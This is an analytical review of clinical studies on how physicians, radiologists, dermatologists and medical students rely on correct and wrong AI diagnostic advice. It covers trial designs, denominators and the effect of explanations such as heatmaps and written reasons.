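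For each patient, the physicians named three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then gave their leading diagnosis and the next steps. Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted gap of 18.3 points.

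Most of the overall score depended on the leading diagnosis. According to the registry entry copied in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the best leading diagnosis earned 18 points, while each plausible alternative or correct finding earned one. The registration from April 2025, before the trial began, had offered at most two points for the leading diagnosis. The heavier weight makes the overall score more sensitive to the effect the trial was meant to detect, physicians being led to the wrong answer, but it also makes the 14 points weak evidence about the rest of their reasoning.

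The errors probably lowered scores on the flawed vignettes by more than 14 points. The plan to compare the groups case by case suggests that the averages cover all six vignettes. If they do, and if the errors affected only the three vignettes that contained them, scores on those three were about 28 points lower. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Physicians who didn't look at the advice can't have been misled by it, so on the same assumptions those who did look lost about 40 points per flawed vignette.

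Both groups diagnosed the same patients, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap, as it might if the correct and wrong suggestions belonged to different cases. But no group worked without ChatGPT, so the 14-point gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of whatever help correct advice would have given, and the trial can't separate the two. Other trials don't settle the question. *Augmentation or erosion* describes one by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. That would suggest the lost help was almost nothing, but the trial involved different physicians, different cases and an older model.

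Every participant had taken the course, so the trial also can't show whether the course helped. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points or 30. The trial does show that 20 hours of instruction and the freedom to ignore the chatbot were not enough to prevent the loss.

### Telling physicians which answers to doubt

The Lahore group then tested a way to reduce the loss. In the nudge trial mentioned earlier, Qazi and colleagues gave 72 physicians with AI training six vignettes and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. This time both groups received the errors, but one group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating averaged from three language models of different families.

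The confidence interval for this group's 7.6-point advantage is 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit is probably real but could be anywhere from trivial to large. The results don't show that the cues recovered about half of the 14 points lost in the first trial, because the second trial used a newer model and had no group with error-free advice.

The traffic light may have helped physicians in two ways. A red light could have prompted them to recheck the patient's findings to see what was wrong. Or they could have simply dropped recommendations with a red light and kept those with a green one, deferring to three other models instead of ChatGPT. Either way, their scores would rise as long as the lights were mostly right. Cases where the light is wrong, such as a planted error that all three models approve, would help show which happened. A physician who checks the findings might still catch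 the error, while one who follows the light would accept it with more confidence than without the light.

The group also received both cues together, so the trial can't show which one worked. The traffic light is the likelier cause, because the general accuracy figure is the same for every case and doesn't help identify cases where the advice is wrong.

### Whether the bias is towards machines

Most of these papers have "automation bias" in their titles, but results like those of the first Lahore trial may show only the ordinary effect of wrong information, not a bias towards machines. Doctors given wrong information will do worse than doctors given correct information, whether the information comes from ChatGPT, a textbook with a misprint or a colleague. Calling the gap automation bias implies that the automation contributed to it, and a trial in which all the advice comes from ChatGPT can't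 test that.

Automation bias is usually defined as accepting automated advice without enough checking, so the term can apply even to doctors who would have trusted a colleague as readily. A lower score doesn't show that a physician failed to check, however, because a physician may look up every finding, weigh a subtle error carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion.

The stronger reading, that people follow wrong advice more because a machine gave it, is easier to test. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed chest X-rays from eight patients to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with written findings and a diagnosis. This advice was correct for six patients and wrong for two, and which two varied at random between participants. Radiologists had prepared all the advice, but a random half of the participants were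 told it came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and the others that it came from "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. The instructions said both had a record on par with experts in the field.

Radiologists gave the right answer about 40 percentage points more often with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38 points more often. Labelling the advice as coming from AI or from a person made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. This supports the objection, because wrong advice lowered accuracy about as much when it seemed to come from a person as when it seemed to come from AI.

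The radiologists rated the same advice as significantly lower in quality when it was attributed to the AI rather than to Dr Johnson, but they followed it just as readily. A survey of their opinions alone would have suggested that they were wary of AI.

The label could still have an effect, even though the difference was not significant. For the internal and emergency physicians, the estimate is compatible with odds of a right answer nearly twice as high under one label as under the other. Anyone who rejected a wrong diagnosis was credited with a right answer, even if the alternative they proposed was also wrong, so the experiment measured how often participants followed the advice rather than how accurate their diagnoses were. Like the mammography experiment, it had no unaided group.

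Gaube and colleagues call a physician "susceptible" if they accepted both wrong diagnoses, which 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians did. Each physician saw only two wrong diagnoses, however, so many could have accepted both by chance. Judging from the published percentages, radiologists accepted wrong advice half the time. If every radiologist had had a 50% chance of accepting each wrong diagnosis, 25% would have accepted both. The same calculation for the other physicians, who accepted 62% of wrong diagnoses, gives 39%. The observed figures are close to these, so they are only slight evidence that some physicians are gullible by disposition. The difference between the specialties is better supported, and it agrees with the imaging studies in which less experienced readers accepted wrong advice more often.

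Software also differs from a colleague in ways other than its label. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually ask a colleague after looking at the case, whereas software may offer its answer before they have formed a view. In the experiment, advice from both Dr Johnson and the AI arrived unasked with the X-ray. Dr Johnson could not be questioned or express doubt, which is more like software than a colleague. An experiment that changes only the adviser's name therefore cannot detect any harm that automation causes through its timing or by answering every case with the same assurance.

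### What a study needs before it can speak of automation bias

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainees in breast imaging, classified a response as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. This rule attributes to the AI even the matching mistakes that trainees would have made alone. Experiments therefore need an unaided group that works on the same cases. As the selective prediction study shows, this group must also not know that an AI system has declined to answer. Experiments also need to randomly assign correct and wrong advice to the same cases, so that errors caused by difficult cases aren't attributed to the advice.

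With these two features, researchers can measure how much damage wrong advice does. To attribute the damage to automation, they also need a group that receives the same wrong advice from a human source of equal standing, preferably when clinicians would normally ask for it. To claim that clinicians failed to check the advice, researchers have to record checking. Levy and colleagues logged how often participants searched the vocabulary for a better label, and eye-tracking can record how clinicians check images. Reading times are a poor substitute because readers get faster with practice, which could also explain why times fell over the course of the mammography experiment.

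A study of dizziness, for example, might give general practitioners a vignette of a woman with vestibular migraine. A third of them would see no suggestion, a third would see an incorrect suggestion of BPPV from software, and a third would see the same suggestion in a note from a colleague described as equally reliable. The doctors would have to click to see the description of her eye movements. If both groups with advice diagnosed BPPV equally often, and more often than the unaided doctors, the wrong information alone would be enough to explain the difference. Automation bias in the strong sense would require the doctors with the software to choose BPPV more often than those with the colleague's note, and to open the description of the eye movements less often.

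## Studies that record the clinician's answer before and after the advice

In such a study, a general practitioner might read a vignette, correctly answer "vestibular migraine", then change the answer to BPPV after the software suggests it. The two answers show that the clinician gave up a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. This is the most direct evidence of deference a study can collect, and researchers don't need to estimate what other doctors would have done.

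*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* did not record participants' answers before they saw the advice. Participants accepted 374 of 748 deliberately wrong recommendations, but that count includes an unknown number of mistakes they would have made without the advice.

In the judge-advisor system, people give their own answer, see the advice, and then give a final answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls this a classic framework for research on AI advice. One weakness is that people sometimes change an answer just because they get a second look. A rough way to check for this is to measure how often they abandon a correct answer that the advice agreed with. If they rarely do, the second look alone probably explains few of the other changes, although agreement also gives people less reason to reconsider.

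### How answering first can change the final answer

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image, and eight had to record their own findings before seeing it. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its output from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. On findings that experts seldom dispute, those who answered first were slightly less accurate when the AI was right (94% against 96%) and slightly more accurate when it was wrong (66% against 62%). These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they suggest that answering first makes people less willing to accept both right and wrong advice without making them better at telling which is which. After seeing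 the AI's output, the radiologists who had answered first revised only 5% of the findings on which they and the AI disagreed.

First-answer studies may understate deference for this reason, but studies that show the advice at once may overstate it. According to *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), people who see the advice alongside the question have less incentive to engage with the task, which can make over-reliance artificially high. Which design gives a misleading estimate depends on how clinicians will use the product.

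Clinicians who answer before seeing the advice can still follow it closely. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), five junior endocrinologists diagnosed 82 difficult cases alone and then reviewed them with an AI system. The correlation between their final answers and the system's was 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 for three other junior specialists and three residents who had the system from the start. Junior specialists working alone correctly diagnosed only 35% of these rare diseases, so they may have had little attachment to their first answers. The groups were also so small that differences between individuals could explain the result.

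People may also put less effort into a first answer if they know that help is coming. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, randomly assigned 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists, either to diagnose cases without AI or to answer, see a suggestion from GPT-5 and answer again. The doctors without AI included the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases. The AI group's first answers did so in only 25.4%, though this group was somewhat less experienced, which may account for part of the gap. After seeing the suggestions, the AI group reached 57.5%, which was 32 percentage points above its own first answers but only 20 above the doctors without AI.

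When a chatbot gives the advice, the clinician's first answer can influence that advice too. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in overall score between physicians who consulted a customised GPT-4 first (85%) and those who answered first (82%). But the physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chatbot, and the transcripts suggested that its analysis leaned towards those answers, despite an instruction to assess the case independently. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the advice before the clinician answers.

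### Dermatology questions with cited sources

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used errors the AI system made on its own instead of planting wrong answers. The system, CORA, is a language model that searches medical texts and cites passages to support its answers. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, the physician chose an answer, saw CORA's answer and citations, rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their own answer. The invitation to the study did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

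The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% before the advice to 82.6% after it. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

The published counts can also be split by whether CORA was right. In the 644 decisions with correct advice, physicians' accuracy rose from 73% before the advice to 90% after it. In the 92 with wrong advice, it fell from 52% to 34%. The physicians' lower initial accuracy on those 92 decisions suggests that CORA tended to fail on questions that doctors also find hard. Planted errors follow this pattern only if researchers place them on hard questions.

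Relative AI reliance, the share of wrong first answers that physicians changed to correct ones after correct advice, was 64.3% (110 of 171). Relative self-reliance, the share of right first answers that they kept against wrong advice, was 64.6% (31 of 48). In the other 17 cases, physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice. They also did so in six of 473 cases with correct advice. This low rate suggests that reconsidering alone probably explains few of the 17 changes, though Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group that reconsidered without advice.

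The physicians gave up a third of their right answers when CORA's advice was wrong, but following CORA more often would have improved their results. In 219 decisions, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. The physicians ended up right in 141 of these, and would have been right in 171 if they had always accepted CORA's answer. Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker, and by that standard the physicians probably relied on CORA too little, though they had no way of knowing how accurate it was.

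Their reliance varied greatly with how they rated the citations:

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answer changed to correct advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Right first answer kept against wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When physicians saw support for a wrong answer, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases (65%), not far below the 77% rate at which they adopted correct advice with apparent support. Chanda and colleagues conclude that the citations made wrong answers look well founded.

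The ratings can't establish this, because the researchers did not randomise how supportive the citations were, and no physician saw CORA's answers without them. A physician who already doubted an answer may have rated its citations lower than a wavering physician would have rated similar ones. The instructions, repeated above every rating, told physicians to judge the support separately from the answer, but people can't easily set aside an opinion they have just formed. The ratings may therefore partly reflect a change of mind that was already under way. The estimate of 35% is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 53%.

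Trusting citations that seemed to support an answer was reasonable overall. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of them saw at least one supportive citation, and 66% of the time otherwise. But apparent support didn't help identify wrong answers whose citations also seemed supportive.

### Lung pathology and the choice of denominator

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases twice, four weeks apart, once with an AI model's output and once without, which gave 5,264 pairs of readings. Accuracy was 83.2% without the model and 91.7% with it. In the 797 pairs where the unaided reading was wrong and the model's output was correct, the aided reading was correct 473 times.

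The model was wrong in 120 of the assisted readings, which amounts to 15 cases that all eight pathologists saw. In 12 of those readings, a pathologist who was right without the model gave its wrong diagnosis. How large that harm looks depends on the denominator:

| Denominator | Rate of harmful adoption |
|---|---|
| All assisted readings | 12 of 5,264 (0.2%) |
| Readings with wrong output | 12 of 120 (10%) |
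| Readings with wrong output where the pathologist was right unaided | 12 of 34 (35%) |

The 0.2% in the paper's discussion is a fair estimate of how often this model would do such harm on similar cases, but it is low mainly because the model was seldom wrong. If the pathologists had behaved the same way with a model that was wrong in 20% of readings, the rate would have been 2%. The 35%, which corresponds to what Chanda and colleagues measured, is the figure that describes the pathologists' ability to keep a right answer.

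The ordinary follow rate would err in the opposite direction, by overstating reliance. The final diagnosis matched the wrong output in 93 of 120 readings (77.5%), but in 81 of those the pathologist was also wrong unaided. The pathologists got 86 of the 120 wrong without the model and 94 wrong with it, a net increase of eight errors.

Pathologists may have deferred to the model in some of the 81 readings. Three of the four tasks had only two possible answers, so a pathologist who was wrong unaided had already given the model's wrong answer. The fourth task, which accounts for 45 of the 81 readings, was to name the organ where a tumour had started. In those readings, a pathologist could have switched from a different wrong organ to the model's.

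Pathologists in this trial did the assisted and unaided readings a month apart, so they were not defending an answer they had just typed. This avoids the stubbornness that Fogliato and colleagues seem to have found. But half of the pathologists did the assisted reading first, and anyone may read a difficult slide differently a month later, so some of the 12 changes could be ordinary inconsistency. In 20 readings, under 0.5% of the relevant ones, pathologists were right unaided and wrong with the model even though its output was correct. That rate may understate inconsistency, because correct output also helps to prevent such slips. Having a group read every case twice without the model would have measured inconsistency better.

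### Dermatologists who rarely changed their answers

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, planted errors and found much less reliance of any kind. In an online study, 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from 0 ("definitely benign") to 100 ("definitely malignant"). After seeing the AI's rating of each image on the same kind of scale, they could change their own. The AI gave no explanation. The researchers told participants that the AI was 80% accurate and had it give wrong ratings for five of the 24 images.

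The dermatologists' accuracy rose only from 64% to 65%. They changed 139 of 1,384 wrong answers to match correct advice (10%) and abandoned 82 of 569 right answers after wrong advice (14%). The paper describes the second result as high self-reliance, at 85.6%, but the dermatologists kept most of their right answers because they rarely changed any answer. When they disagreed with the AI, they were slightly more likely to switch to its answer if it was wrong than if it was right.

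Differences between the images may explain why wrong advice did marginally better. Küper and colleagues chose at random which five images would get wrong advice, but the dermatologists' first answers were right 51% of the time on those images and 67% on the others. The wrong advice apparently fell on harder images, where the dermatologists may have been unsure even when their first answer was right.

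The scoring also affects how much reliance the study detects. An answer counted as right only if the rating was above 60 for a malignant lesion, or from 1 to 40 for a benign one. If a doctor rated a melanoma at 30, saw the AI's rating of 80 and moved to 55, the study counted this as keeping a wrong answer, even though the doctor had moved halfway towards the advice. If a doctor moved from 62 to 58 on a malignant lesion after wrong advice, it counted as abandoning a right answer. The cut-offs probably don't hide much reliance, however, because on average the dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the distance from their own rating to the AI's.

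Dermatologists who reported more trust in the system changed more of their wrong answers to right ones after seeing its advice, but also more of their right answers to wrong ones. More experienced dermatologists tended to make fewer changes of both kinds. Trust and experience therefore seem to have affected the dermatologists' willingness to accept advice more than their ability to judge it.

### Why the rates differ

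Put on the same denominators, the three studies compare as follows:

| | Chanda and colleagues | Guo, Zhang and colleagues | Küper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions with wrong advice | 92 of 736 (12.5%) | 120 of 5,264 (2.3%) | 1,115 of 5,352 (21%) |
| Wrong answers corrected with correct advice | 64% | 59% | 10% |
| Right answers lost with wrong advice | 35% | 35% | 14% |
| Accuracy on wrong advice, without and then with it | 52%, 34% | 28%, 22% | 51%, 44% |

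The pathology trial and the study of CORA disagree much less than they appear to, because the 0.2% and 35% figures use different denominators. The match at 35% may still be due to chance, since it rests on 34 decisions in one study and 48 in the other, and the 34 decisions involve at most 15 cases.

Several features of the study's design may instead explain the low rates among Küper and colleagues' dermatologists. Their first answer stayed on the screen as a slider position, so keeping it took no effort. The AI gave only a number, whereas CORA's users had to read and rate passages before answering again. The dermatologists also learned how they had done only at the end, and a specialist who is right 64% of the time but believes the figure is 90% has no reason to defer to a system advertised as 80% accurate. No study varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

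General practitioners with dizzy patients might differ from all three groups. If they seldom recognise vestibular migraine, their first answers in those cases will seldom be correct. A study could then find few correct answers abandoned, even if the doctors accepted the advice every time it wrongly suggested BPPV.

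## Experiments that change the explanation and keep the advice

Every physician in the study by Chanda and colleagues saw CORA's citations, so the results couldn't show how much the citations had persuaded them. To measure that, researchers have to give comparable people the same wrong advice with no explanation or a different kind of explanation. Bussone and colleagues did this for balance disorders by comparing full and partial lists of facts, but with only seven participants. Several later experiments have had more than a hundred.

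Average results are of little use for this question. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance with AI. Performance improved in five, stayed the same in six and got worse in two. Even in the five where it improved, the reason may be only that clinicians accepted more advice from systems that were usually right.

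### Heatmaps and boxes on X-rays

US regulators have asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians notice a faulty model when the explanation exposes the fault. In the trial, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with respiratory failure. Each saw six AI predictions, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps on the chest X-rays.

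Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Clinicians working alone were right 73% of the time. The accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy. On the X-ray of one patient without pneumonia, the heatmap highlighted bones instead of lungs, because bone density indicates age, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

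That heatmap was truthful and contained the evidence needed to reject the prediction. But to use that evidence, a clinician had to know what the colours meant, notice that they were in the wrong place and conclude that the prediction was worthless. A clinician who thought the highlighting on the collarbone was only slightly imprecise would have missed the warning.

Heatmaps also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons described in the 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* The neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, then with the prediction and a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The heatmap always came last, so this small gain may have come from another look at the scan.

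RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment with 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant looked at eight chest X-rays, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI system that was wrong in a quarter of cases. The advice came with either a box around the suspicious area (a "local" explanation), which is easier to understand than a heatmap, or similar X-rays from earlier patients (a "global" explanation).

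| Accuracy | Box on the X-ray | Similar X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| With correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| With wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes clearly did better than the other kind of explanation when the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the researchers found no evidence of a difference, but only about 440 of the 1,760 decisions involved wrong advice, so they could have missed a moderate one. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so either kind could have been better or worse than none.

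On these figures, the boxes may have helped physicians tell correct advice from wrong advice, as well as persuading them to accept it. Their discrimination score (d′) was about 0.74 with boxes and 0.41 with similar X-rays, assuming that every right answer after correct advice and every wrong answer after wrong advice came from accepting the advice. A physician can look inside a box and see whether there is a shadow. But physicians also decided faster with boxes, even when the advice was wrong. The researchers took this speed as a sign of "simple trust", or roughly reliance without verification, but it is ambiguous because a box also saves the time it takes to find the right part of the image.

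### Written reasons for right and wrong advice

Kayser and colleagues compared heatmaps with written explanations. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays: 20 with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The conditions came in random order. For each X-ray, the system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and 30% of its suggestions were wrong. Participants believed they were using four AI models, but the same classifier made all the suggestions.

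When the advice was wrong, participants with written reasons alone were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with heatmaps alone and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. Participants spent about 43 seconds on an X-ray with written reasons and 36 seconds on one without any explanation, so haste doesn't explain the lower accuracy with written reasons.

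Three radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, separately from the diagnosis. An explanation could, for example, accurately describe a shadow at the base of the left lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. When the diagnosis was wrong but the written explanation was fairly accurate, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. The accurate statements about the X-ray seem to have made the wrong diagnosis more believable.

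Explanations that combined text with a heatmap worked best when their quality matched that of the advice, with sound reasons for correct diagnoses and poor ones for wrong diagnoses. Participants were then 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation. Text alone brought no such gain. However, a hospital couldn't show only matching explanations, because it would have to know which diagnoses were wrong.

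*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; final version in Nature Medicine, August 2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind, in which 623 people without medical training tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the model was wrong about two. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see only the prediction and its confidence, or to also see a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation. The table shows how much each kind of advice changed people's accuracy, in percentage points, compared with working unaided.

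| | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The more an explanation helped with correct advice, the more it hurt with wrong advice. This would be expected if the explanations differed mainly in persuasiveness. The differences between neighbouring rows are small, but the extra harm from written explanations compared with the prediction alone was statistically significant (p = 0.035).

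Adding written reasons to the prediction raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the model was wrong. On those figures, the reasons improve overall accuracy whenever the model is right more than about 58% of the time. This model was right 83% of the time, so the people who were most easily misled also improved the most overall.

GPT-4V, an older language model that can interpret images, received the classifier's predictions and wrote the explanations for them. When the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, one reason GPT-4V gave was that the mole's two halves did not match. The explanations rarely invented features, but they often applied loose criteria to features that were faint or only partly present. A dermatologist knows that harmless moles can also be lopsided, but a layperson may not. Zewe reports in *The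 benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

Medical students could be persuaded in the same way. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 students in their fourth to sixth year each answered 15 exam questions about which of five drugs to prescribe. For each question, they divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o and divided the points again. The recommendation was wrong 27% of the time. A random draw of cards determined whether the recommendations a student saw came with reasons.

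Reasons raised the average probability that students gave the right drug from 87.4% to 93.7% when the advice was correct, and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the advice was wrong. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox* by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, gives a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6 points for the same 3,855 decisions. The effects go in the same direction in both versions, but their sizes differ, which is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

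The effect is clearer when students are grouped by their first answer. Among those who first favoured a wrong drug and then received correct advice, adding reasons raised the probability they assigned to the right drug from 74.6% to 88.4%. Among those who first favoured the right drug and then received wrong advice, adding reasons lowered it from 35.7% to 21.3%. The shift was about 14 percentage points in both groups, with no sign that the reasons were less convincing when the advice was wrong.

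Half of the students saw two drugs with percentages, such as 70% and 30%, instead of a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty this way made wrong explanations more harmful, since adding explanations to wrong advice lowered these students' scores by 6.6 points and the other students' scores by only 3.1. But the standard errors are 2.4 and 2.1 points, so the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance. Students who saw percentages also did better with wrong advice than those who didn't, both without explanations (18.2% against 10.4%) and with them (11.6% against 7.3%), probably because the second drug was sometimes the right one.

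### How accurate the students treated the advice as being

Khanna and colleagues also worked out how much the students must have trusted the advice. Suppose a student thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain drug is right, and the AI then recommends it. How far the student should move depends on how often the AI is right. If a wrong recommendation is equally likely to name any of the four wrong drugs, Bayes' rule gives:

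new probability = p × μ ÷ [p × μ + (1 − p) × (1 − μ) ÷ 4]

Here p is the student's initial probability for the recommended drug and μ is the AI's accuracy. With p at 30% and μ at 73%, the new probability is 82%.

The researchers ran this calculation backwards. They took the probabilities that a student gave before and after the advice and solved for μ, the accuracy that would justify the change. A student who moved from 30% to 85% treated the AI as if it were right about 77% of the time. (The paper gives 85% for this example, but its own formula gives 77%.) The averages were as follows:

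| Accuracy implied by the students' answers | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| Wrong advice | 75.8% | 79.2% |

The AI's true accuracy was 73%, but students treated correct advice with reasons as if the AI were 15.2 percentage points more accurate. They overrated correct advice without reasons by 10.9 points, so most of the excess did not come from the reasons. Reasons added 4.3 points when the advice was correct and about three when it was wrong. A student who starts out 30% confident in the advised answer would be justified in moving to 82%. That student moves to 90% at the implied accuracy without reasons, 83.9%, and to 93% at the implied accuracy with reasons, 88.2%.

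Some of the 15.2 points may be learning rather than over-trust. The calculation assumes that a student learns only which drug the AI picked. But a written reason can include a fact the student had forgotten, such as the target cholesterol level after a heart attack, and a student who recognises the fact as true has good grounds to move further than the AI's record alone would justify. However, the students moved just as far when the facts led to the wrong drug.

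The paper attributes this to language models writing equally good reasons for right and wrong recommendations, which gives readers no way to tell which are right. Its mathematical model assumes this rather than showing it. The radiologists who rated explanations for Kayser and colleagues found much less correct information in those for wrong advice. Those explanations therefore contained a clue to the error, but people who saw only the text made poor use of it. However, a different language model wrote them, and reasons can be equally fluent without being equally accurate.

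### Why wrong advice seemed not to harm physicians

Xu and colleagues ran a second experiment with 153 primary care physicians, who had to name a skin disease from a photograph alone. They could enter three diagnoses, and the main measure was whether the first was right. About 21% of the AI's predictions were wrong. The physicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with written explanations. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, whatever the explanation.

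Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes expertise as a "firewall" that protected these physicians. But only 11.5% of their first diagnoses, made without AI, were right, so wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy. A physician who wrongly diagnosed eczema and then switched to the AI's wrong suggestion of Lyme disease had deferred to the AI, but scored zero for that patient both times. To detect this deference, the researchers would have to count how often physicians named the AI's wrong diagnosis before and after seeing it.

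Xu and colleagues' separate measure of deference has the same weakness. They call physicians "deferential" if they got every case wrong that the AI got wrong, but each physician saw only two or three such cases. If the physicians had ignored the AI and been right 11.5% of the time, about three quarters of them would still have counted as deferential. This definition also partly explains why deferential physicians were less accurate to begin with, since weaker physicians are more likely to miss all of those cases unaided.

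The physicians' better results with the bare prediction are also uncertain. The 8.1-point difference from written explanations was not statistically significant (p = 0.268), and the data are compatible with anything from a 21-point disadvantage for written explanations to a four-point advantage. One benefit of written explanations was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. Physicians can order a test or ask a dermatologist when they know which diagnoses they are less sure of.

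### Step-by-step reasoning and a list of alternatives

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 trial by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, seems to contradict the other results. The researchers randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. One group saw a short answer, another a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, and the third step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis. All the radiologists diagnosed the same 20 patients, using a brief description and one or two scans for each, and typed in their answers. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in place and planted none.

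| | Short answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Patients for whom the AI's first diagnosis was right | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Follow rate, correct diagnoses | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Follow rate, wrong diagnoses | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Accuracy compared with no AI | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |

(The ranges are there because the researchers calculated separate rates for cases in which the explanation itself was correct and incorrect.)

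Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct its errors. It may have helped compared with the list, but it did not help compared with the short answer, since radiologists in those two groups followed wrong diagnoses about equally often. The reasoning did lead radiologists to accept more of the correct diagnoses, which could raise accuracy even if they caught no more errors.

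The advice also changed with the format. GPT-4 produced a new answer for each format, and its step-by-step answers were right for one more patient in 20 than its short answers. That one patient could account for up to five of the 7.2 points between the two groups. When the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained (p = 0.016). When they kept only the patients for whom every format was right or every format was wrong, they found no significant advantage. Accuracy on those patients was 90% with the short answer, 94% with step-by-step reasoning and 96% with the list. For accuracy to be that high, the advice must have been right for nearly all of those patients, so these results are weak evidence of how radiologists handle wrong advice.

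The short answer averaged 63 words and often repeated the patient's findings as a brief rationale, so the trial compared a long explanation with a short one more than it compared an explanation with none.

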